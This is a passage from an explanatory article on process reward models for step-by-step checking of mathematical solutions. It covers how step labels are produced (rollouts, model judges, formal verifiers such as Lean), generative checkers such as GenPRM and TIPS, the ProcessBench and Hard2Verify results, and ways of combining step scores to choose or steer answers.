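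OmegaPRM also keeps the rollouts in a tree and searches the unsuccessful ones for further errors. It prefers those with a high value of

0.5^(1 − c) × 0.9^(length / 500)

where c is the success rate at the point where the rollout began and length is in tokens. High values go to short rollouts that failed from a promising start, much like the convincing wrong answers that OpenAI chose for its annotators. With the same computing budget, Luo and colleagues got 15 million labels from OmegaPRM and 200,000 from checking every step, a 75-fold difference.

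The search relies on every check being right. If the completer recovers from an early mistake, the search discards the half of the solution that contains the mistake and can only mark a later step. To limit this, Luo and colleagues ran 32 rollouts on each problem beforehand and dropped any problem on which all or none succeeded.

Luo and colleagues tested the labels by training a PRM on them and using it to weight the votes among 64 solutions per problem. Google's Gemini Pro then got 69.4% of MATH-500 right, compared with 67.6% using a PRM trained on PRM800K and 67.2% using plain majority voting. The researchers describe a rise from 51%, but that was the model's accuracy with a single solution, so plain majority voting accounts for most of the gain.

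### What a rollout label measures

A rollout label estimates the chance that a particular completer will reach the right answer from a given point. A stronger completer would give the same step a different label, although the step's correctness would not change. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* that training on rollouts produces something closer to a *value model*, which predicts future success, than to a PRM, which judges the current step. An ORM's running score also predicts future success, so a PRM trained this way shares some of an ORM's weaknesses.

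This affects how to combine the step scores. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. If each is a forecast of the final answer, the last forecast already accounts for the earlier steps, and multiplying counts the same information repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues, who work on Alibaba's Qwen models, found that the last score worked best for PRMs trained on rollouts, while the product or the minimum suited those trained on human or model judgments, though two publicly released PRMs trained on rollouts did slightly better with the product.

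### A stronger model as judge

A language model can also grade the steps directly. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct a problem and a solution in numbered paragraphs, and told it to check each paragraph in turn, explain any error and stop at the first one. This method needs no answer key or rollouts, but any mistakes the model makes in grading end up in the labels.

To compare the sources of labels, the team trained 7-billion-parameter PRMs on different data. It tested the models on ProcessBench, where a model must find the first wrong step in a solution, and on picking the best of eight solutions. The ProcessBench score, F1, is the harmonic mean of accuracy on faulty and correct solutions, so a model cannot do well by approving everything.

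| Source of step labels | Solutions | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Judge, Qwen data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The judge and the second set of rollouts labeled the same solutions, so their labels can be compared directly, and the judge's were better for finding errors. Human labels did best despite being the smallest dataset, even on olympiad problems harder than any in PRM800K. The PRM trained on Qwen's rollouts approved 91.2% of the sound solutions to GSM8K problems but only 41.3% of those to the harder OlympiadBench problems. This gap would be expected if rollouts often mark correct steps as wrong on hard problems.

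The last three rows rank in the reverse order on best-of-8 accuracy. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to trace errors. Their generator often reached right answers through faulty steps, especially on hard problems. Best-of-8 counts such solutions as successes, so a PRM that correctly marks them down can score lower. The differences are small, though, and simple majority voting beat all four PRMs with 66.2%.

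This casts doubt on some earlier evidence for rollouts. *Math-Shepherd* and Luo and colleagues both reported that rollout labels outperformed PRM800K, but they judged the PRMs mainly by the answers they helped select. ProcessBench includes solutions that contain a wrong step but reach the right answer. Among those from Omni-MATH, the hardest of the four problem sets, the PRM trained on *Math-Shepherd* data found the first error in 1.2% of cases, compared with 28.2% for the PRM trained on human labels.

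Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods, keeping a solution only if the judge and the rollouts agreed on where the first error was. About 40% of the 860,000 solutions remained. A PRM trained on these found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels. Hard and soft labels performed similarly before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. Luo and colleagues had found the opposite on a small test set of their own, where PRMs classified 70.1% of steps correctly when trained on soft labels and 63.3% when trained on hard labels.

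The Qwen team's final 7-billion-parameter PRM, trained on filtered data, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The judge that helped filter its data, a model ten times larger, scored 61.2. Filtering by agreement seems to remove many mistakes that only one of the two methods makes, but it can't remove those they share. It also discards disputed cases, which may be the most useful ones to label. Zheng and colleagues describe ActPRM, a system in which people label only the steps where the automatic signal is uncertain.

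Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, use a model's probabilities in place of its written verdict. They insert a plus sign after each step before a supposed first error and a minus sign after the error itself. If the supposed error is at step j, its score is

S(j) = log p⁻ⱼ + Σ log p⁺ₜ, summed over the steps t before j

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the model gives to the two signs. They score many solutions together, so that the model can use earlier ones as examples, and train a PRM to choose error positions with high scores. On ProcessBench, it was up to 15 percentage points more accurate than the same model judging solutions one at a time. Joint scoring has its own weakness, which the team had to correct: the score could become very high when every solution in a batch had its error at the same position, wherever the real errors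 were.

### Step rewards from answer labels alone

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from a model trained only on whether final answers are right. They start with two copies of a language model, freeze one as a reference and train the other. The reward for a whole solution y to a problem x is

r(y) = β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained and reference models give to the solution, and β is a constant. Training raises r for right answers and lowers it for wrong ones, as for any ORM. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its parts, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per step:

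rₜ = β log [π(sₜ | x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁) / π_ref(sₜ | x, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)]

Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05. At that value, a step that is twice as likely under the trained model as under the reference scores 0.05 × log 2, or about +0.035, and a step that is half as likely scores about −0.035. Computing these scores requires no step labels and no completer.

The running total after step t also has a meaning. Yuan and colleagues prove that

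r₁ + … + rₜ = β log E[exp(r(y) / β)]

where E is the average over all the ways in which the reference model might finish the solution. When β is very large, the right-hand side approaches the mean final reward, which resembles a soft rollout label. When β is close to zero, it approaches the highest possible reward, which resembles a hard one. An implicit step reward is therefore the change in a forecast of success, and it can be positive for a wrong step that makes the right answer more likely.

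The result assumes only that the answer reward has the log-ratio form. However, the average is over the reward the model has learned, and the proof does not guarantee that this reward is accurate. A model that has learned to recognise good answers by their style would make the same mistake when scoring steps. The data must also be varied enough to show which steps deserve credit, as in the method of Jia and colleagues.

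On MATH-500, the simplest version of this method used about one thirty-ninth of the computing power of a reimplementation of *Math-Shepherd*, counting data collection and training. Its average best-of-N accuracy was 48.4%, compared with 47.8% for *Math-Shepherd*. On its own, it did not beat majority voting, but combining the two did. A version trained on pairs of right and wrong solutions averaged 50.4%. Further training on rollout labels did not help, though Yuan and colleagues caution that noise in those labels may be why.

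The method is less good at locating mistakes. Zhang and colleagues tested two released PRMs of this type, which scored 31.2 and 31.3 on ProcessBench. Both rejected more than half of the sound solutions to GSM8K problems. Implicit rewards seem to be an efficient way to rank solutions, but there is little evidence so far that they can identify which step is wrong.

### Logic software as the grader

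For some problems, a program can determine whether a step is valid. *Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) introduced FoVer, in which a language model writes step-by-step solutions to formal logic problems and formal proof tasks. Z3, an automated solver, checks the logic steps, and Isabelle, a proof checker, checks the proof steps. To test whether a step follows from earlier statements, a solver can add the step's negation to them and look for a contradiction. If there is one, the step is valid. The labels require no answer key, rollouts or judge, and the problems need no translation because they are already in formal notation.

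When a problem is written in ordinary language, the solver can check only some aspects of each step. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) grades models that translate such problems into Z3's notation one statement at a time. A step fails at once if the notation is malformed, or if the statements so far contradict one another in a problem that should have a solution. A language model judges everything else, and a second one resolves its disagreements with Z3. The training data also include originally correct translations in which a program has corrupted one statement. Z3 confirms that the change alters the meaning, so the error's exact position is known.

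Graders trained on such labels seem to improve on ordinary problems as well, including mathematics and general reasoning. Rahman and Alsharari (2026), in *VeriBound*, try to explain this with a mathematical bound. Leaving out terms that shrink as the training data grow, it has the form

error on new tasks ≤ error on the training labels + Δ + D × (1 + 2L)

Here Δ is the share of labels that the formal tool gets wrong, and L limits how sharply the PRM's score can change between similar steps. D measures how much the distributions of steps in the two kinds of task differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). A line of symbolic logic is almost never the same text as a sentence about pens, so D should be close to 1. The right-hand side then exceeds 1, which makes the bound uninformative. Rahman and Alsharari report that their bounds fit six benchmarks closely, but that would require a much smaller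 D than their definition suggests. It is still not known why the skill transfers.

Formal labels can also train a model to check proofs written in ordinary mathematical prose, as in *LeanPRM* (2026). The model labels each step and then gives a verdict on the whole proof. If the proof contains an error, the model's reward for its step labels is the share of correct steps it approves multiplied by the share of incorrect steps it flags, so approving every step or rejecting every step scores zero. This product makes up 70% of the total reward, and the verdict makes up the other 30%.

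A PRM trained on perfect labels can still make mistakes. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) distinguishes a learned grader, which predicts whether a step is right and which a generator can learn to exploit, from a program that checks the step.

### Lean and the cost of translation

In a proof assistant such as Lean, a person or a model writes the proof in a formal language, and the software accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms and from results it has already checked. An accepted proof therefore cannot contain a trace error, so checking the outcome also checks the process. Step labels are still useful for unfinished or failed proofs. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses Lean to check each *tactic*, a command that advances the proof, and turns the results into step rewards without human labels or a learned grader.

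In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), the company had put its results fully into Lean. Hours earlier, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had posted about his own progress with Levent Alpöge and also reported proofs verified in Lean.

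Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so a mistranslated statement can still have a valid proof. People still have to check the statement and its definitions, though these are far shorter than the proof. In *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, Loeffler and Stoll (2025) formally stated the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. They wrote the statement for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, as part of a larger project to formalize the theory of the functions involved.

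Translation requires that preparation because every concept in a proof needs a formal definition before Lean can check anything about it. Translation also makes proofs longer, because a formal proof has to spell out steps that a mathematician would skip. Models can now do much of the translating, which researchers call *autoformalization*, but someone then has to check the translation. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* does this by testing whether a model's version is logically equivalent to a reference version, which must already exist.

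Much everyday reasoning can't be usefully translated into a formal language. Lean can confirm that 60 − 24 = 36, but not that selling 24 pens singly calls for subtraction, because that depends on reading the story correctly. Nor can it check a step that weighs two witnesses' accounts or judges whether a study's sample was large enough. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* notes that when a model acts in the world, for example by browsing websites, the correctness of a single action is often unclear and has to be estimated from what eventually happens. Rollouts work the same way, but they need an outcome that a program can check. The long-range forecasts and policy choices that first led Ought to argue for process supervision have neither a formal language nor an answer key, so a person or another model has to judge the steps.

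## Checkers that explain their verdicts, and how well they find errors

The PRMs in the DeepMind and OpenAI experiments read a solution and output one number per step. Because they write no analysis, they cannot spend longer on a difficult step than on an easy one of the same length, and nobody can see why a step received a low score. Since 2025, several teams have built checkers that write a chain of thought analyzing a step before they judge it.

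*ScalePRM* (2025) gives the two output formats in symbols. A checker that only gives verdicts outputs v₁, …, vₙ for the steps and y for the whole solution. A checker that reasons outputs (τ₁, v₁), …, (τₙ, vₙ) and y, where τₜ is its written reasoning about step t. The verdict is a word such as "yes" or "no", but a program can still turn it into a score. The survey by Zheng and colleagues gives the usual formula:

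rₜ = exp(q_yes) / (exp(q_yes) + exp(q_no))

Here q_yes and q_no are the network's raw outputs for the two words. If q_yes exceeds q_no by 2, the score is 0.88. The scores tend to cluster near 0 and 1, so they give little information about how likely the checker's verdict is to be correct.

### GenPRM: an analysis and a program for every step

In *GenPRM*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a checker to analyse each step in words and then write a short Python program to test it. A computer runs the program and returns the output to the checker, which then gives a yes-or-no verdict on the step. For the faulty step 60 − 24 = 32 in the pen problem, the program might print 36, which would show the mistake. The checker's input for each later step includes its earlier analyses and program outputs.

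To make the training data, the team had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model write solutions to 7,500 problems from MATH. They began each solution with "Step 1:" so that the model would number its steps. They sampled up to 2,048 solutions per problem and kept only the problems that had both correct and incorrect ones. They ran 32 to 128 rollouts from each step, with more for harder problems.

Instead of hard rollout labels, which can pass a harmful step, Zhao and colleagues used a ratio:

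Pₜ = (success rate after step t) / (success rate before step t)

A step counts as correct if Pₜ is at least 0.8. In the lucky solution to the pen problem, the success rate fell from 7 in 8 to 1 in 8 after 60 − 24 = 32. The ratio is about 0.14, so this method marks the step as wrong, while the hard label passed it. The next mistake, 32 ÷ 4 = 9, raises the success rate back to 7 in 8, so it would still pass.

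Next, a larger reasoning model, Alibaba's QwQ-32B, wrote an analysis and a program for every step. The team kept a solution only if a language-model judge agreed with the rollout-based label on every step, which removed about half and left 23,000 examples. Finally, they trained models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to imitate the analyses, programs and verdicts.

On ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step, the 7-billion-parameter GenPRM scored 75.2. A model of the same size, trained on the same data without the analyses and programs, scored 60.0. Checking each step eight times and averaging the scores raised GenPRM to 80.5. Most of the gain over the model without analyses and programs came from the written analyses. With eight checks, a version trained on analyses alone reached 78.8, and one trained on programs alone reached 69.6. The ratio labels helped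 a little, as using hard labels instead lowered the single-check score from 75.2 to 73.2.

Writing out these explanations uses many tokens. On a set of competition problems, Zhao and colleagues found that with a small token budget, generating more solutions and taking a majority vote worked better than using GenPRM. GenPRM did better only when the budget was large.

### ThinkPRM and StepWiser

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) needed far fewer examples to train their checkers. They had a reasoning model check solutions from PRM800K and kept 1,000 analyses whose verdicts matched the human label on every step. These analyses use about 8,000 labels, or 1% of the dataset. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on them took four and a half hours on one graphics processor. The resulting checkers, called ThinkPRM, scored up to 8 points higher on ProcessBench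 than number-only PRMs built on the same base models and trained on all of PRM800K.

Much of the training seems to teach models to stay on task and reach a verdict. Untrained models often gave no verdict, because some tried to solve the problem themselves and others repeated themselves until they ran out of tokens. Changing a few words of the instructions could move the score by 3 or 4 points. Inaccurate analyses often ran to 7,000 or 8,000 tokens, while ThinkPRM's analyses stayed between about 1,000 and 5,000.

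In *StepWiser*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a checker with reinforcement learning instead of imitation. The checker sees the problem, the earlier steps and one new step, then writes an analysis and gives a verdict. It earns a reward of 1 if the verdict matches a label derived from 16 rollouts, and 0 otherwise. The 7-billion-parameter checker scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 39.7 for a PRM that was trained on the same labels but outputs only a number.

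Producing the labels took 14 days on eight graphics processors, and training took another five. The team also had to balance correct and incorrect steps in the training data. In one comparison, when 56.5% of the steps were correct, the score fell from 60.5 to 47.9 because the checker learned to approve too many steps.

The table compares these checkers with TIPS, a method from September 2026 that uses no step labels in training.

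| | Training data | Training objective | Output | Work per solution checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenPRM | 23,000 examples, filtered by rollouts and a judge | Imitate analyses, programs and verdicts | Analysis, program and verdict for each step | One analysis and one program run per step |
| ThinkPRM | 1,000 analyses, filtered by human step labels | Imitate analyses and verdicts | One analysis with a verdict on every step | About 1,000 to 5,000 tokens |
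| StepWiser | Solutions to 40,000 problems, with rollout labels | Match the label of each step | Analysis and verdict for one step | One analysis per step, about seven in all |
| TIPS | 3,200 solutions, labeled right or wrong | Judge the final answer correctly | One analysis, step verdicts and a final verdict | About 1,800 tokens for the smaller-scoring version |

### TIPS: step checking from answer labels

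Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) observe in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that when a language model can think before judging an answer, it often checks the solution step by step and rejects the answer if it finds an error. Rewarding correct verdicts on the answer might therefore improve the step checking too.

In TIPS, the model reads a problem and a solution, writes its thoughts, labels every step 1 or 0, and then labels the answer 1 or 0. The reward is 1 if the answer label is right and 0 if it is wrong, regardless of the step labels. The model makes several attempts at checking each solution. Training compares each attempt's reward with the average, much as DeepSeek's algorithm does, and applies the result to every token of the attempt, including the thoughts and step labels. Attempts that find real errors should judge the answer correctly more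 often, so training should make that kind of checking more common.

Fan and colleagues support this idea with an inequality from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information that the written thoughts Z contain about the true step labels Y, beyond what the model's internal representation R already contains. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about whether the answer is right (D) before the model starts to write, H_b(P_e) is the uncertainty that corresponds to the model's error rate P_e, and H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about D that would remain if all the step labels were known. Suppose the answer is equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand (1 bit), the final verdict is wrong 10% of the time (0.47 bits), and the step labels determine whether the answer is right (0 bits). The thoughts must then contain at least 0.53 bits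 of information about the step labels.

The inequality does not guarantee that the checker can locate the error. A chain of thought containing only the correct final verdict would also satisfy it, because knowing that a solution fails already gives some information about its steps. The case for TIPS therefore depends on its experiments.

Fan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen3, each with 4 billion parameters, on 3,200 solutions to MATH problems. The version that reasons at length improved from 60.3 to 85.2 on ProcessBench, and the other version from 63.8 to 77.7. For comparison, the team trained the second version with three other methods:

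- A PRM trained on rollout labels, with extra steps to remove noise, scored 61.7.
- The implicit method of Yuan and colleagues, which also uses only answer labels, scored 26.7 with the same 3,200 solutions and 41.5 with 197,000.
- AutoPSV, another number-only method that uses answer labels, scored 28.6 and 45.3 with the same two amounts of data.

Training raised the model's score by 13.9 points when it could think before giving its labels, but by only 0.7 points when it could not. The improvement does not come from getting better at mathematics. Training the same model to solve problems left its ProcessBench score at 62.8, slightly below where it started, and TIPS barely changed the reasoning version's results on two mathematics competitions.

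Two annotators with doctoral-level training then read 60 of the lower-scoring version's checks. It had located the first error correctly in 47, but in 9 of those, about one in five, its explanation was wrong or incomplete. Better error-finding did little to improve the choice of answers. When the reasoning version picked the best of eight solutions, it was right 72.8% of the time before training and 73.3% after.

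### Are step labels still necessary?

TIPS shows that a checker can become good at finding wrong steps without training on step labels. The training still requires problems with known answers, and researchers still need human step labels to test whether it worked.

Other evidence favours step labels. Khalifa and colleagues trained a small version of ThinkPRM on analyses selected in two ways. Analyses whose verdicts matched all the human step labels produced a much better checker than analyses whose final verdict matched the answer key, even though there were only half as many of them. Xiong and colleagues compared StepWiser with *RL Tango* (2025), an earlier system that trains a generator and a step-by-step checker together and rewards the checker for its final verdict. RL Tango's checker scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, while StepWiser scored 61.9. The two systems also differed in data and training,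 so the gap does not measure the value of step labels alone.

These results may differ because the studies used different models. StepWiser and RL Tango both used Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion parameters, and Fan and colleagues found that TIPS was unstable on such a model. The model's final verdicts kept improving, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell, apparently because it had learned to guess whether an answer was right without checking the steps properly. A related model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's outputs did not have this problem. Answer labels may be enough for a model that already checks steps carefully, while a weaker one may first need step labels or examples of good checking. Nobody has yet settled this by training the same reasoning checker on the same solutions, once with each kind of reward.

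### Three tests of finding errors

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, collected 3,400 solutions to problems from GSM8K, MATH and two sets of olympiad-level problems, written by 12 open models. People with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked the first error in each solution, with the reference solution to help them. Three annotators had to agree, and the team added up to two more when they did not. If there was still no agreement, they discarded the solution, which happened about 30% of the time. The score is

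F1 = 2 × A_error × A_sound / (A_error + A_sound)

A_error is the share of faulty solutions in which the checker finds the exact first error, and A_sound is the share of sound solutions that it passes. A checker with an A_sound of 95% and an A_error of 40% scores 56, below the simple average of 67.5.

PRMBench, from 2025, has a label for every step. A language model inserted errors into correct solutions from PRM800K, and people checked the results. The position of each error is therefore known in advance, but inserted errors may not resemble the ones models make on their own. Work on reasoning checkers has mostly reported ProcessBench scores instead.

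*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test built from 80 recent olympiad problems, most of which ask for a proof or another open-ended response. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 200 solutions to these problems, with 1,860 steps in total. Annotators, most of them with graduate training in mathematics, spent over 500 hours labeling the steps, and each label went through three rounds of review. A step fails if it is wrong, depends on an earlier mistake or uses a result without enough justification. By this standard, 42% of the steps failed.

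The table shows F1 scores for finding the first error, with trained PRMs listed before general models that only received a prompt. The Hard2Verify scores use the same formula.

| Checker | Type | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIPS, 4 billion parameters | Trained, writes an analysis | 85.2 | – |
| GenPRM, 32 billion, eight checks | Trained, writes an analysis | 82.6 | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, 72 billion | Trained, number only | 78.3 | 37.3 |
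| UniversalPRM, 7 billion | Trained, number only | 74.3 | 26.0 |
| StepWiser, 7 billion, eight checks | Trained, writes an analysis | 64.1 | – |
| ThinkPRM, 14 billion | Trained, writes an analysis | 59.1 | – |
| o1-mini | Prompted judge | 87.9 | – |
| GPT-5.4-Instruct | Prompted judge | 79.4 | – |
| Claude-4.7-Opus | Prompted judge | 79.3 | – |
| GPT-5 | Prompted judge | – | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Prompted judge | – | 52.5 |
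| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | Prompted judge | 58.0 | 2.5 |

OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 reasoning model with no special training as a checker, has the top ProcessBench score. A good general reasoner can therefore match or beat a dedicated PRM, although TIPS gets close with a very small model. Scores in the high eighties may be near the limit of what ProcessBench can measure, since some of its labels are probably wrong. The first three annotators agreed on fewer than half of the faulty solutions from its hardest problem set.

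Checkers that scored well on ProcessBench did much worse on Hard2Verify, which uses frontier mathematics. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM fell from 78.3 to 37.3, and Llama-3.3 from 58.0 to 2.5. The Hard2Verify scores date from October 2025, before GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2, so they do not cover the best current models.

### How checkers miss errors

Weak checkers on Hard2Verify failed mainly by approving nearly every step. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it only for a single input, and an open model from ByteDance accepted the step without mentioning the gap. Longer reasoning helped, raising the score of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B at judging individual steps from 59.7 at low effort to 70.9 at high effort. Taking a majority vote over as many as 16 low-effort checks barely helped, presumably because such checks tend to miss the same gaps.

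Checkers can also miss trace errors. Zheng and colleagues found these errors in 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to GSM8K problems and in 51.8% of those to the hardest problems in ProcessBench. Rollout labels often mark them as correct, and the reward in TIPS could train checkers to do the same. If a checker notices that 60 − 24 = 32 is wrong in the lucky solution and concludes that the answer must be wrong too, it gets no reward, because 27 dollars is correct. A checker that misses both mistakes gets the full reward. Training on easier problems reduces this effect, since lucky solutions are rarer there. Most problems in Hard2Verify have no short final answer that could mislead a checker in this way.

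It is less clear whether checkers overlook errors late in long solutions. ProcessBench is a poor test of this, because its solutions average between five and nine steps and a large share of the first errors come in the first six. It also scores only the first error, so misjudging later steps doesn't affect a checker's score. Still, there are reasons to expect checkers to do worse on late steps. Khalifa and colleagues noticed that once ThinkPRM had called one step wrong, it became more likely to call later steps wrong, so an early false alarm could make the rest of its verdicts less reliable. Checkers that write one long analysis can also run out of tokens before they reach the end.

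### Where does a step begin and end?

All of these methods require a solution that is already divided into steps. The usual rule is to start a new step at every blank line, but this can separate a sentence from the equation it introduces, leaving the checker with a fragment it cannot judge. GenPRM's numbered steps avoid this for newly written solutions. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues had a language model move the line breaks so that each step made sense by itself.

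Xiong and colleagues trained the generator to divide its own reasoning into steps that each serve a single purpose. For their larger model, this cut the average number of steps from 9.9 to 6.8 without changing accuracy on MATH-500. It also reduced the compute needed for labeling, because each step needs its own rollouts. The survey by Zheng and colleagues describes another approach, AdaptiveStep, which divides the text according to the model's confidence.

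The problem is much worse for today's reasoning models. Xiong and colleagues report that blank lines split these models' chains into more than 150 fragments of about 30 tokens each. At 16 rollouts per fragment, labeling one solution would take at least 2,400 completions. The researchers expected self-marked steps to help but lacked the computing power to test this.

When a model backtracks, it is unclear what a step's label should mean. Suppose a model writes "60 − 24 = 32. Wait, that should be 36" and then solves the problem correctly. If the whole passage is one step, it ends in a correct result and should probably pass. If the correction is a separate step, the first step contains an error, and a test for the first error would count the whole solution as faulty. A rollout label might pass the first step either way, because the model often recovers. The corrected mistake hardly matters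 when choosing a reliable answer, but it does matter when training a model to subtract correctly. A checker for long reasoning therefore needs a rule for corrected mistakes. The labels in ProcessBench and Hard2Verify, which come from solutions written up as a series of steps, do not provide one.

### Checking steps outside mathematics

ThinkPRM was trained only on mathematics but also helped choose answers in two other fields. It beat a PRM that outputs only a number by 8 percentage points on 86 doctoral-level physics questions and by 4.5 points on 200 programming problems. These gains amount to about seven questions and nine problems, so the results are encouraging but imprecise. Both fields also have answers that a computer can check.

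Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on *agents*, models that carry out tasks by searching the web or using other software. On AgentProcessBench, their best checker identified the first error correctly in 49.1% of cases, up from 43.7% before training. Gains were smaller than in mathematics, and one model got worse at checking searches for facts. An agent can fail because it never looked up something it needed, even if every step it took seems reasonable. In such cases, knowing that the task failed does little to help a checker judge the steps.

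The survey by Zheng and colleagues lists PRMs for programming, medicine, translation and web navigation. Many still get their labels from automated tests or small sets of human examples. The medical system MedS3, for instance, started with about 8,000 examples that people had selected and expanded them automatically.

*SymDiag* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tries to extend logic software to general and scientific reasoning. The system translates each step into the logic language Prolog in two independent ways, then checks whether the step follows from what came before. If the two translations disagree, it treats this as a translation error instead of a reasoning error. When a step fails, the system can return a counterexample or name a missing premise, which a person can verify more easily than a language model's verdict. For evaluation, the team manually checked 240 solutions, 30 from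 each of eight datasets in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. This is a small sample compared with the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench.

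## Choosing and steering answers with step scores

A system can let the generator finish several solutions and then use a PRM's step scores to choose one as its answer. It can also use the scores earlier, to decide which unfinished solutions to continue.

### Combining the scores

The usual ways to grade a whole solution are to multiply its step scores, take the lowest one or take the last one. These rules can disagree. If one solution has ten steps scoring 0.95 each and another has three steps scoring 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70, the second gets the higher grade under multiplication (about 0.69 against 0.60), but the first gets the higher grade under the other two rules (0.95 against 0.70).

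| Solution | Product | Minimum | Last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Steps at 0.99, 0.99 and 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The product ranks the short solution higher, while the other two rules rank the long one higher. If the scores are accurate probabilities, the product is the better guide, because ten steps with a 5% risk each give a 40% chance of at least one error. But PRM scores are rarely that accurate. If a PRM gives 0.95 to every routine step, a solution scores lower just for showing more of its working. The minimum does not penalize length, but it cannot distinguish a solution with one doubtful step from one with five.

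In practice, the choice between product and minimum seems to matter little. Lightman and colleagues tried both on their 500 test problems. With neutral steps counted as correct, the product gave 78.2% and the minimum 77.6%; with neutral steps counted as incorrect, the figures were 77.4% and 77.8%. The best and worst results differ by four problems. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* compared six rules on 23 sets of mathematics problems. The last score, the average, the minimum and the product all gave between 72.0% and 72.7%. Summing the scores, which rewards long solutions, gave 67.6%, and taking the highest score, which ignores every step but the best one, gave 68.8%.

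In *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, Snell and colleagues (2024) found that the last step's score worked best for a PRM trained on soft rollout labels. Using only that score treats the PRM like an ORM, yet the PRM still chose better answers than an ORM built on the same base model. They suggest that training on step labels may improve a grader even when its earlier step scores are not used.

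A PRM can also drift towards grading answers under the other rules. Zhang and colleagues examined four public PRMs and found that the lowest score fell on the final step in more than 40% of solutions. That step usually contains the answer, so taking the minimum score for these solutions usually means grading the answer.

### Votes weighted by score

With a score for each finished solution, a system can return the highest scorer (best-of-N) or combine the scores with majority voting. Weighted voting gives each possible answer a the total

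W(a) = Σ r(yᵢ), summed over the solutions yᵢ whose final answer is a

where r(yᵢ) is the score of solution yᵢ. The system picks the answer with the largest total, then returns the highest-scoring solution that reached it. Suppose a generator writes six solutions to the pen problem, whose correct answer is 27 dollars.

| Final answer | Scores | Votes | Highest score | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
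| 24 | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 27 | 0.8, 0.6 | 2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 36 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

Majority voting returns 24, because the generator often makes the same mistake. Best-of-N returns 36, because the grader scores one wrong solution too highly. Weighted voting returns the correct answer, 27, but it can still fail when the grader gives high scores to solutions that share a common mistake.

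Uesato and colleagues found that weighted voting lowered final-answer error by about one percentage point compared with choosing the highest-scoring solution. Lightman and colleagues saw no noticeable gain from weighted voting, perhaps because their process reward model (PRM) overrated fewer solutions.

Better grading could still improve accuracy a lot. In *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search*, at least one of eight solutions was right 79.8% of the time, so a perfect grader would have scored 79.8%. Majority voting scored 71.4% and the best PRM rule scored 72.7%, a gain of only 1.3 points out of a possible 8.4.

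A model that is better at finding errors may not be much better at choosing solutions, either. Zhang and colleagues tested a PRM and an ORM with 72 billion parameters each. The PRM scored 78.3 on ProcessBench and the ORM only 38.9. But when each model chose one of eight solutions, the PRM averaged 69.3% and the ORM 68.9%. For problems with short, checkable answers, an ORM may be enough to choose among finished solutions.

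### Steering a solution before it is finished

Best-of-N uses much of its computation to finish solutions that went wrong early. *Beam search* is meant to avoid this by discarding weak partial solutions. In the version that Snell and colleagues used, the generator might write 16 first steps. The PRM scores them, and a program keeps the best four. The generator then writes four continuations of each, which brings the total back to 16, and the cycle repeats until the solutions are complete. A weighted vote then picks the answer. In the pen problem, beam search with a good PRM would discard the step 60 − 24 = 32 before the generator counted the bundles.

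*Lookahead search* has the generator write a few more steps before the PRM scores a candidate. This should make the score more reliable, but with k extra steps it takes about k + 1 times as much computation as beam search. *Monte Carlo tree search* runs partial solutions to the end, scores the results and uses those scores to decide which earlier branches to explore next.

### Correct so far, or likely to succeed?

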